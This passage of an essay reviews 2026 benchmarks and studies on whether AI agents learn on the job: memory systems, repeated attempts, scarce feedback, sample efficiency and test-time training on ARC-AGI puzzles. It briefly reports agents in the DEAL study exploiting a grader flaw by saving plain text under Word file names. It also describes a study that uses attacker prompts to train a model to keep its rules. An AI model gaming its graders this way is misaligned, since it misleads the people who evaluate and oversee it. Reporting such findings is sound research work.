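A hard problem lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

One of the benchmark's six tasks is to forecast sales for a furniture retailer with stores in three cities. Each year the agent sees one store's sales for the past year and predicts demand at all three. The retailer's system deletes older records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43% of the maximum without memory and 83% with the full history so far in its context window. It gained 40 of a possible 57 points, a normalised gain of 71%.

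The other tasks are fixing bugs in two code repositories, finding the occupied channels in a radio band, estimating patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and answering questions about an unfamiliar database. Together they contain 301 problems. In each task, the problems share something the agent can discover only by working on them. In the database, for instance, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars.

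Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in context did best of the 12 systems, with an average normalised gain of 25.4%. This is clear evidence that a frozen model can learn across problems. The figure may understate the learning, because some of the maximum scores are impossible to achieve. For a perfect score on the database task, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions, including the first, when it has never seen the database, without running any exploratory queries.

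A large gain can also come from a very poor starting point. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system on the survival task, but its estimates were still worse than giving every group of patients the average survival rate. Without memory, the model's estimates were worse still.

### Notes against the full record

A system built to manage memory ought to beat one that simply keeps everything in its context window. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, such systems usually didn't. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with four kinds of memory:

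| Memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, the playbook method of Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

In the revised figures on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Mem0 has a slightly higher gain than full context (22.4% against 18.9%), but full context still has the higher overall score. The margins of error in the original results are wide enough that either could be better. The leaderboard still lists the same 12 systems, so it includes no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

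Keeping notes can make an agent perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds with a notepad and 317 with no memory (the big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets). The opponent's style changes four times during the task, so the agent may have written down how to beat one style and kept playing that way after the style changed.

Other failures are easier to trace. In the sales task, an agent saw that it had predicted too many sales in New York and cut its forecast for a king-size bed frame to about 228 a year, with no growth. A year later it decided this was too low and forecast that sales would climb from 321 to 580, letting the latest result override everything it had seen before. In the survival task, an agent had useful evidence from earlier studies but decided that it did not apply to the current one, and gave the same estimate for 28 of the 36 groups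 of patients.

A summary can also preserve a wrong conclusion. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on newly invented text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player combines ingredients to make gems. One method, EvoTest, rewrites the agent's instructions between games. After a single combination failed, it rewrote them to rule out many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the original record could have seen that this instruction was based on only one failure.

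*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) isolates the effect of written skills more directly. Agents work through 100 tasks in a field such as law or finance, from easy to hard, and get feedback after each one. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they started every task afresh. They averaged 0.585 when they kept the record of earlier tasks and feedback, and 0.582 when they could also write and revise a library of skills. The library usually helped on tasks that required an exact answer, while the record alone was usually better for open-ended work. The older GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, which suggests that it wrote them too narrowly.

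Keeping everything is not always best, though, and a memory method that helps one model can lower another's score. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest scored higher on average than the plain record in Li and colleagues' games. Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its harness summarised the context at 250,000 tokens than when it let the window nearly fill. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary.

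### Newer models learn more

Li and colleagues tested newer models than Asawa and colleagues did, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They used 20 games designed so that ordinary knowledge doesn't help much. In one, a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard achieves nothing. The agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is especially hard, and keeps records between attempts. Li and colleagues compare its average score in the last two or three attempts with its average in the first two or three.

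| Player | Average score | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best human on each game | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Except for Opus 5, these models all used OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. Replaying a game does not by itself raise scores. In a simpler harness that discarded everything between attempts, Kimi K3's score rose by only 0.3 points and Opus 5's fell by 5.1.

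The agents improved about as much as the best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game. This is strong evidence against premise 4 in its plain form, at least over five or ten attempts. But the best human on each game reached a higher peak than any agent, 84.3 against 81.8 for Claude Code with Opus 5. After a bad game, the top three humans set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often repeated a strategy that partly worked. In Earthborne Rangers, for example, some models kept returning to one deck.

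In half the games, characters or layouts change between attempts while the hidden rules stay the same. Agents improved more slowly in these games. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and 2.2 when the details did, while Opus 5's gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Weaker agents sometimes remembered that the third item on a menu had worked and chose the third item again after the menu had changed.

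The flat result in Earthborne Rangers also no longer holds for newer models. During the summer, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under conditions close to the agents', and 13 of them finished. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person.

A higher score could again come from a stronger start rather than learning, so Epoch AI now compares agents that play ten games with agents that play two. At the end of July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, it added five objectives to Opus 5.5's score in one setting, and two or three to the scores of other leading models. Epoch AI attributes the change partly to better notes. An outside audit of the July version had found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

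GPT-6 Astra also discovered how to exploit a card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and slow travel, a trick the best human player had used too. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning about the whole game. But more practice still doesn't bring steady progress. Epoch AI tried 18 games instead of 10, saw little benefit and dropped the longer test to save money.

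### One long run or six fresh starts

An agent's best score can rise over repeated attempts through luck alone. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested for this on long tasks such as repairing large programs and analysing scientific data. Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. In one condition, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best fresh start scored 36.1, so luck cannot explain all the progress.

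Those 6.9 points include gains from continuing unfinished work as well as from lessons learned. An agent that has spent two hours writing a program can keep improving it, even if it has learned nothing that would help with another program. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructed the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in twelve hours, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. The agent used the feedback to find the weakest part of the analysis and concentrated on that. This is a kind of learning, but the test ends with the task, so we don't know how much of it would have helped the agent with a second analysis.

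Zhu and colleagues also measured progress over time on all 134 of their tasks. Averaged together, the scores closely follow this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β controls how sharply the curve rises. Progress slows as the score nears S_max. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve, so it made about three-quarters of its progress in the first two hours. A person may still be getting better at a job after six months, which is a much longer timescale, though Zhu and colleagues tested no people on the same tasks.

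Newer models improve faster. On 18 tasks where models had similar first attempts, the improvement over two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Some of this may come from greater skill at programming or analysis, which makes each revision better, rather than from a greater ability to learn from feedback.

A longer context window also helped. Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points more after twelve hours with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such benefit in their AI research tasks, perhaps because a separate coding agent kept much of the detail out of the main model's window.

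### A second attempt after feedback

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has tasks that look more like office work. Professionals wrote 120 of them, covering 89 occupational roles, and each has five levels. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews the design of a processor core, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts fixes for an older version, tests its security and writes a notice for customers. Later levels draw on findings from earlier ones. To pass a level and move on to the next, an agent has to satisfy every item on a detailed checklist.

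The test team ran 17 combinations of model and harness under two sets of rules. The first allowed one submission per level. Under the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best under both, passing 42.2% of levels with a single submission and 47.7% when a revision was allowed. Across the 17 combinations, allowing a revision raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

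That increase doesn't necessarily mean the agent has learned anything it will keep for later tasks. An agent told that its formatting was wrong can fix it and pass, then make the same mistake in the next task.

A second attempt can raise the score even without feedback. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing any level on each attempt and never learns. With one attempt per level, it passes about 39% of all levels on average, because failing a level locks the ones above it. With two independent attempts, its chance of passing each level rises to 91%, and it passes about 76% of levels on average. The actual increase was far smaller, which suggests that most failures were not bad luck. Even with a hint, the agents usually couldn't find or fix what was wrong.

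The low totals don't prove a failure to learn either. With two submissions, Opus 5 completed all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks, but it passed 66% of the second levels it reached and 70% of the fifth. The tasks in which it reached the later levels were probably easier for it, so these pass rates don't show whether it learned.

The agents kept notes and skills from one task to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes testing whether these helped by running the same agents again with their memory reset before every task, but the team has not reported such a run. Without that comparison, the benchmark measures how well agents handle long, connected work more than how much they gain from experience.

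### Where the gains fall

Premise 5 depends on whether agents improve most where they are weak. Two of the benchmarks report enough detail to check this, and their results conflict.

Here are the results for Sonnet 4.6, the best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests, as percentages of each task's maximum score:

| Task | Without memory | With memory | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 43 | 83 | 71% |
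| Bug fixes | 37 | 51 | 23% |
| Poker | 28 | 30 | 3% |
| Radio channels | 22 | 41 | 24% |
| Patient survival | 18 | 24 | 7% |
| Database questions | 16 | 38 | 25% |

The system's best task without memory was sales forecasting, which also improved the most. The standard deviation of the system's six scores roughly doubled, from 10 points to 20. The spread also grew for the next two systems in the ranking, GPT-5.4 with full context and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

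The gains probably depended more on how useful the earlier work was than on how well the agent did at the start. Database questions started lowest and still had the second-largest gain. Old sales records are directly relevant to a new forecast, and the agent sees a score every year. In poker, luck makes it hard to tell whether a strategy is working, and in the survival task the agent never learns its score.

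Guan and colleagues' results for three models look different. Each cell gives the score out of 100 when the model started every task afresh, followed by its score when it kept its experience and skills:

| Field | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 23.1 → 30.8 | 71.8 → 72.3 | 70.7 → 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 → 20.0 | 67.0 → 74.5 | 66.0 → 65.2 |
| Law | 28.6 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 62.9 | 55.6 → 59.5 |
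| Finance | 13.5 → 18.5 | 43.5 → 49.5 | 41.4 → 44.2 |
| Healthcare | 29.7 → 42.4 | 37.9 → 61.4 | 42.2 → 63.1 |
| Standard deviation | 7.9 → 8.6 | 13.1 → 8.9 | 12.0 → 9.8 |

Experience made the two stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7, more even across fields. GPT-5.3-Codex gained most in healthcare, its weakest field, and least in office work, its strongest. But nearly all of this change came from healthcare. With healthcare excluded, the standard deviation across fields falls only from 10.8 to 9.9 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 11.2 to 10.9 for Opus 4.7. Finance, the other weak field, hardly caught up.

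It is also unclear what the models learned in healthcare. On questions with one short correct answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86%. Feedback on earlier questions may have taught it reusable medical reasoning, or only what form the answers should take. Learning the form is useful on the job, but it is a much smaller improvement than the rise in score suggests.

What an agent learns can also depend on skills it already has. An agent that learns by programming, for example, will learn most from problems that a program can analyse. In one of Li and colleagues' games, successful agents wrote programs to work out the hidden rules and check their predictions. Opus 5.5 beat the best human at that game, but the best human did better at the gem game, where the player has to keep looking for new strategies.

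These benchmarks barely test the models' best-documented weakness, vision. Epoch AI chose a game that needs little spatial reasoning and gave a text tool for finding routes to agents that struggled with the map. Zhu and colleagues left out tasks whose difficulty is mainly visual, and Li and colleagues' games are entirely in text. These are sensible choices for a test of learning, because an agent that can't see the board can't show what it has learned. But they leave out the failures, such as miscounting rings in a picture, where it is least clear whether experience would help.

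## How much a system can learn from scarce feedback at work

In the 2026 benchmarks, agents gained most where earlier results were useful for later tasks. Premise 5 is that a model able to learn on the job would fill its gaps wherever it worked. This requires every kind of work to produce results that are useful for later tasks.

Jobs differ greatly in the feedback they provide. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with fixed weights, distinguishes feedback that only shows whether a task succeeded, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved, from feedback that gives the right answer, as an expert reviewer might. Many duties produce neither for months. If a model improves only where feedback is plentiful, learning on the job could reproduce the unevenness that came from training.

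### Checkable and repeatable

Patel returned to the subject in June 2026 with *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He was puzzled that models had improved so slowly at computer use, meaning work done by clicking through websites and apps, because the results are easy to check, such as whether an online order went through. He attributed the slow progress partly to a shortage of visual training data and to video, which uses about a million tokens of context an hour.

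He thinks people underrate another cause, which is that a model can get good at a skill only if it is "grindable" as well as checkable. A skill is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of the task. This is simple in coding, where a thousand agents can each get a copy of the same software project and try to add the same missing feature. But they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

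Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once coding models could build faithful copies of popular sites. Work on this had already begun. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes how a coding agent running on GPT-5.2 rebuilt real websites from screenshots and wrote scripts to reset them between attempts. Computer use has since improved. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Patel's explanation, but better vision may also have helped, as scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, rose from 76.9% to 92.7%.

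Court cases, elections and new companies are much harder to practise. Their results may take years, and nobody can rerun a trial a thousand times with one argument changed to find out which argument won it.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable tasks the practice data doesn't exist. Training text is full of advice about negotiating a deal but has few records of the steps people took. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. Even a vastly more efficient learner would gain nothing without relevant data.

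Reed concludes that models will get this data only by working in the real economy. That supports half of premise 5, since work would supply data that training can't. But Reed also attributes models' unevenness mainly to how training data is distributed, and feedback at work is unevenly distributed too.

So far, the clearest commercial success is a model learning a single skill that millions of people share. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Patel points out that it learns the same thing from all of them: which edits programmers accept. He knows of no model that learns different things for different users in this way. One user's session may be enough for a person to learn from but too little to train a model. Even with Cursor's volume of data, Jackson and colleagues found the signal for their larger coding model so noisy that each update needed a large batch.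 They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

### Unreliable self-checking and low sample efficiency

Greenblatt gave a more hopeful account in 2025. He guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjusting. He argued that reinforcement learning could do the same, but that it works less well for AI than this learning does for people, for two reasons. Models are bad at checking their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks. They also have low sample efficiency, so they improve little from each example or attempt. Sample efficiency depends partly on working out which action caused a result, which matters most when results are rare.

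Greenblatt considers both deficits to be matters of degree, and expects both to shrink.

Models are much less sample-efficient than people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a companion essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. The gap persists after this first stage of training. AI developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, whereas an educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

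One reply is that models are still much smaller than brains, and that larger models learn more from the same data. Patel answers with a formula that researchers use to predict a model's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the error in predicting text, and E is the part that no model can remove.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

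In the Chinchilla study, which Patel uses, α is about 0.34 and β is about 0.28. When a developer divides computing power most efficiently between model size and data, the size term (A/N^α) is about 0.82 times the data term (B/D^β). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. It could then train on 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Increasing model size alone therefore can't make up a 50,000-fold difference.

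Better algorithms might learn more from scarce feedback. When a reader asked Greenblatt for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he acknowledged that little was public. Some has appeared since. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma models on choices between responses, using a method that updates the model as choices arrive and accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would reach a thousandfold with a million choices.

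Written comments can also help a system learn more from each example. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested expert feedback on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Fine-tuning on the comments as they arrived closed all or nearly all of the performance gap with up to 20 times less data. Keeping the comments in context closed about a third of the gap. However, the "expert" was another language model, so the feedback was much cheaper than it would be at work.

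### Shallow adaptation and deep skills

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, doubts that early forms of continual learning would change the pattern of a model's strengths. He thinks that predicting text gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep and creative ability only in skills that developers choose by hand, which makes its deep skills uneven.

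Nesov thinks a model could adapt to each job at the shallow level and become useful enough to displace many workers, but its deep skills would stay at the level developers had trained them to. In the magazine example, the model might learn never to open with a question, yet be no better at deciding which fact makes a good opening. The one exception he allows is that a model might learn to run reinforcement learning on itself and so add deep skills. He limits his prediction to roughly 2026 to 2028.

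Shallow ability is hard to distinguish from deep ability in a test. But two experiments in 2026 applied reinforcement learning to work as it arrived, with little feedback per task.

### One lesson from a hundred scenarios

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it worked through 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had standing instructions with several rules, and a second model tried up to three times to make the first break one. A program graded each reply pass or fail and added a short written comment. The system trained a small set of added weights while the work continued.

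Without learning, the model kept to its rules 27.2% of the time. With feedback from earlier scenarios in its context window, the figure fell to 24.1%. Reinforcement learning from the pass or fail verdicts raised it to 43.9%. Self-distillation, which also used the written comments, raised it to 75.2%. The model had trained on all 100 scenarios by the time of these final scores. Earlier in the run, self-distillation averaged 61.2% on scenarios the model had not yet reached.

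Much of the gain came from using the same feedback repeatedly. With self-distillation, the success rate was 75.2% when the system kept each reply for up to 50 updates and 45.3% when it discarded each reply after one.

A hundred scenarios is very little training data, but the comment after a failure is nearly always that the user's message was an attack and that the standing instructions take priority. The scenarios therefore repeat one general lesson, much as Tab's users do on a far larger scale.

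The experiment provides little evidence about how training affected the model's general abilities. Success on earlier scenarios fell by 4.2 points as training went on, compared with 8.9 points for the version that learned in context. But Fallah and colleagues did not test other skills, so the model may, for example, have become too suspicious of ordinary requests without their noticing.

### One score and one comment per task

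*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a test that is closer to office work. It has 1,800 AI research tasks, such as evaluating a method from tables of experimental results, and 2,000 office tasks, such as turning spreadsheets into a formatted workbook. After each task, a simulated user, played by a larger model with a hidden checklist, gives one score and one written comment. The agent must then move on to the next task.

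A single attempt may show that something went wrong without showing what would have worked better, so Tan and colleagues have the agent make seven more attempts after the user responds. Each one starts from a copy of the files as they were before the first attempt. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a checklist and scores the seven attempts. Training then makes the better ones more likely.

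These are the results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model. Each figure is the average gain, in points out of 100, over a frozen version doing the same tasks:

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reusable skills | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| Retrieving past successes as examples | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the one attempt | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on seven extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

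The extra attempts also gave the best results with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma's general abilities did not decline. Its average score on seven standard tests, including mathematics and coding, was 52.9 before the work, 55.2 after the research tasks and 52.9 after the office tasks.

DEAL also provides a measurement of Greenblatt's first deficit. On a sample of 100 research tasks, the seven extra attempts scored 29.9 on average, while the best of each seven averaged 60.1. A perfect judge could therefore have gained 30.1 points by always picking the best attempt. The model's own scoring was less reliable:

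net gain = possible gain − loss from wrong choices = 30.1 − 9.9 ≈ 20.3

Errors in self-checking thus eliminated about a third of the possible gain. Without the user's feedback, they eliminated 16.0 points, or more than half. One comment helped the model check its own work much more accurately, which supports Greenblatt's view that self-checking is a matter of degree.

The simulated user also made mistakes. On office tasks, it sometimes gave partial credit for plain text saved under a Word document's file name, and agents increasingly exploited this during training. Tan and colleagues added a program that gives a score of zero to any file in the wrong format.

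DEAL gives premise 5 little support. Every task came with the same amount of feedback, so the weakest skills had a fair chance to catch up. On a separate set of 200 research tasks, the weakest of the five task types, assembling a research workflow, improved from 14.1 to 28.7. This was the smallest gain of the five, although that type had more practice tasks than most. The standard deviation across the types rose from 7.5 to 9.3. Across five office roles, it barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.4. The test groups are small, but neither result shows performance becoming much more even.

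The agent in DEAL runs reinforcement learning on itself, which is something like what Nesov treats as an exception. It can do this only because a folder of files is easy to copy and reset. A version that ignored the user's feedback still improved from 21.3 to 28.2 on the separate research tasks, so repeated practice helped even without that feedback. This supports Patel's point that a skill must be repeatable as well as checkable.

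### Practice in a simulation

Where nobody can copy the real task, a model might build a simulation of it, which Patel calls "dreaming". (He does not mean the planned Claude Code feature of the same name.) He cites EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, as a precedent. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had played for just as long, because it simulates dozens of games for each real step. Patel imagines a language model that writes practice tasks based on what it has seen at work and then trains on them. He considers this speculative, since the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

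Simulated practice already works for some software tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that an agent scored 50.3% after training with a model that imitated a search engine, compared with 45.6% after training with a live one. The researchers could plant misleading search results to expose the agent's weaknesses. But the benefit shrank when the simulator started without a detailed description of the situation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that a simulator's responses also become less realistic as an agent explores situations the simulator never trained on.

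People are especially hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues found a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer. Reed argues that some information, such as what buyers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist anywhere until a market reveals it. If so, simulation would help most with software, where practice is already easiest.

### Two duties in one job

Suppose that an online shop gives an agent two duties. It handles refund requests, which produce 200 scored outcomes a day, and it negotiates two supplier contracts a year. The contract outcomes are ambiguous, because a good price may reflect skill or only a falling market. The example makes five assumptions:

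- Both duties start at 21.3 points out of 100, the model's starting level on DEAL's separate research tasks.
- The level of each duty depends only on how many outcomes the agent has learned from, and follows the curve in DEAL: 21.9 after 100 outcomes, 28.1 after 200 and 41.2 after 1,800.
- Contract outcomes count in full, despite their ambiguity.
- Practice at one duty doesn't help with the other.
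- A year has 250 working days.

| Time at work | Refund outcomes | Refund level | Contract outcomes | Contract level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 21.3 | 0 |
| 1 day | 200 | 28.1 | 0 | 21.3 | 6.8 |
| 9 days | 1,800 | 41.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| 1 year | 50,000 | 41.2 or more | 2 | About 21.3 | About 20 or more |

An agent that starts out equally good at both duties becomes better at one than the other within two weeks. It would take 50 years to collect 100 contract outcomes, and in DEAL the first 100 outcomes produced almost no improvement.

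Higher sample efficiency helps only if the increase is very large. If the system learned ten times as much from each outcome, the contract duty would still take ten years to reach 28.1. If it learned a thousand times as much, two contracts would be equivalent to 2,000 of the old outcomes, and the duty would reach 41.2 within a year. The gap would then close if refunds had stopped improving by then.

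The example probably exaggerates the drift. Skills carry over to some extent. After DEAL's office tasks, the model's score on an outside test of similar work rose from 55.1 to 59.5. A negotiation also provides more information than its final result, since the supplier answers every offer and a colleague may explain why one of them was a mistake. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up store what it had learned that week in its weights. The rating would only determine whether the lessons were kept, so one bit a week could be enough. But the model would have to recognise for itself which of its moves had helped, and self-checking is one of its weaknesses.

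Whether learning makes the agent more or less even also depends on which duty starts out weaker. If the agent had begun worse at refunds than at contracts, its first days of learning would have made it more even. The biologist's slides could be such a case, since a model might be poor at recognising macrophages in one lab's slides but get many corrections a day, each taking the biologist a few seconds. Premise 5 is most plausible for duties like this one, where feedback is plentiful but no developer outside the lab has access to it.

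## What training on each puzzle in ARC-AGI shows

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test made of coloured grids, comes with only about three worked examples. In 2024, a language model that trained on those examples before answering solved more than twice as many puzzles as it did without that training. This is probably the clearest case of a model closing a gap by adapting to the task. But the researchers deleted what the model had learned from each puzzle before it started the next, and models with fixed weights have since scored higher.

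### Puzzles that nobody can practise for

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI. He defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he wanted tasks that no system could prepare for.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the puzzle format. Each example has an input grid and an output grid of up to 30 by 30 squares, in as many as ten colours. One unstated rule, such as deleting every shape except the largest, turns every input into its output. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new input and get every square right within two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. A solver needs only concepts that children typically acquire before age four, such as what counts as an object.

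Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the average person scores about 60% on a public set of 400. "Easy for people" therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, though most people would miss a fair number.

Neural networks did far worse. In the first contest, in 2020, none scored above 1%, and the winner, with 20%, was a program that searched by brute force through combinations of simple operations. By early 2024 the record was 33%. Chollet and colleagues blame the usual way of building AI, in which a network relates each new situation to ones from its training and does not adapt to what is new.

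The ARC Prize contest began in June 2024, and within five months the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team that achieved that score, had pioneered test-time training on these puzzles the year before.

### Seven minutes of training

MindsAI kept its 2024 system private, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published a similar method in full. They started with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights and fine-tuned it on a large collection of artificial puzzles in the same format. Then, for each test puzzle, they did the following:

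1. **Make practice puzzles.** They held back one of the worked examples and used it as a question, with the others as demonstrations. A puzzle with three examples yields three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. **Multiply them.** They reordered the demonstrations and turned, mirrored and recoloured the grids. With two possible orders, and six turned or mirrored versions besides the original, three practice puzzles become 42. Further changes, such as enlarging the grids, add more, up to a limit of 250.
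3. **Train an add-on.** They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of extra ones on the practice puzzles.
4. **Answer by vote.** The model answered several turned or mirrored versions of the real question, and the software turned each answer back. The three most common answers from each kind of transformation went into a second vote, which chose the two to submit.
5. **Discard the add-on.** The next puzzle began with the original weights.

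The training in the third step minimises this loss:

L(Δ) = −Σ log P(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k; θ, Δ), summed from k = 2 to K

- x_k and y_k are the input and output grids of pair k in a practice puzzle with K pairs. The last pair is the question.
- θ stands for the original weights, and Δ for the add-on, which is all that training changes.
- P is the probability that the model gives to the correct output after it has seen the earlier pairs.

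The sum starts at the second pair because nobody can infer the rule without an example. The whole process took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

Accuracy on the 400 public puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1% when the model was trained on each puzzle's worked examples. The model had those examples in its context window with or without the training, so having them there does not explain the gain.

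Voting also contributed to the 47.1%. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using test-time training on ARC-AGI in 2023, measured the effects of voting and training separately in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). Voting over transformed versions of each puzzle multiplied their accuracy on hidden puzzles by 2.6, and training on each puzzle multiplied it by a further 3.

### Which parts of the method matter

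Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time, using a smaller model with 1 billion weights and 80 of the puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the answer to each practice question | 26 |
| One add-on shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on separate pairs, with no demonstrations | 18 |
| No turned, mirrored or recoloured grids | 13 |
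| No training on the puzzle | 5 |

The transformations mattered most. They work because a person knew in advance that rotating a grid leaves this kind of puzzle essentially the same. Few jobs offer such an easy way to make more examples. A model would learn nothing more about invoices from a mirrored copy of one, for instance.

The gains were smaller without that trick. Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, using ten examples of each. Average accuracy rose from 50.5% with the examples in the prompt to 57.8% after training on them. Accuracy improved by 20 points or more on some tasks, such as matching brackets, but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions.

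The model seems to learn the rule from the examples and not just the format. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which some of the add-ons were trained on examples with wrong outputs. The format was unchanged, but the gain disappeared.

A model also needs a lot of preparation before three examples can help it this much. Chollet and colleagues write that successful test-time training relied heavily on extra puzzles of the same kind, including one collection of 400,000. Without any fine-tuning or examples, the Llama model solved none of the 80 puzzles. A new employee learns a firm's odd conventions without that much practice on similar firms, so test-time training is only loosely comparable to learning on the job.

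### Networks that start from nothing

Test-time training was again part of the winning entry in 2025, on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% by combining test-time training with many synthetic puzzles.

Much smaller systems did without the earlier training. CompressARC starts with just 76,000 random weights and trains them on a single puzzle, with no other data. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A rule that holds for all the examples is shorter than a list of every square, so the shortest description tends to contain the rule, which the network can then use to fill in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-1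 puzzle took about 20 minutes on a gaming chip.

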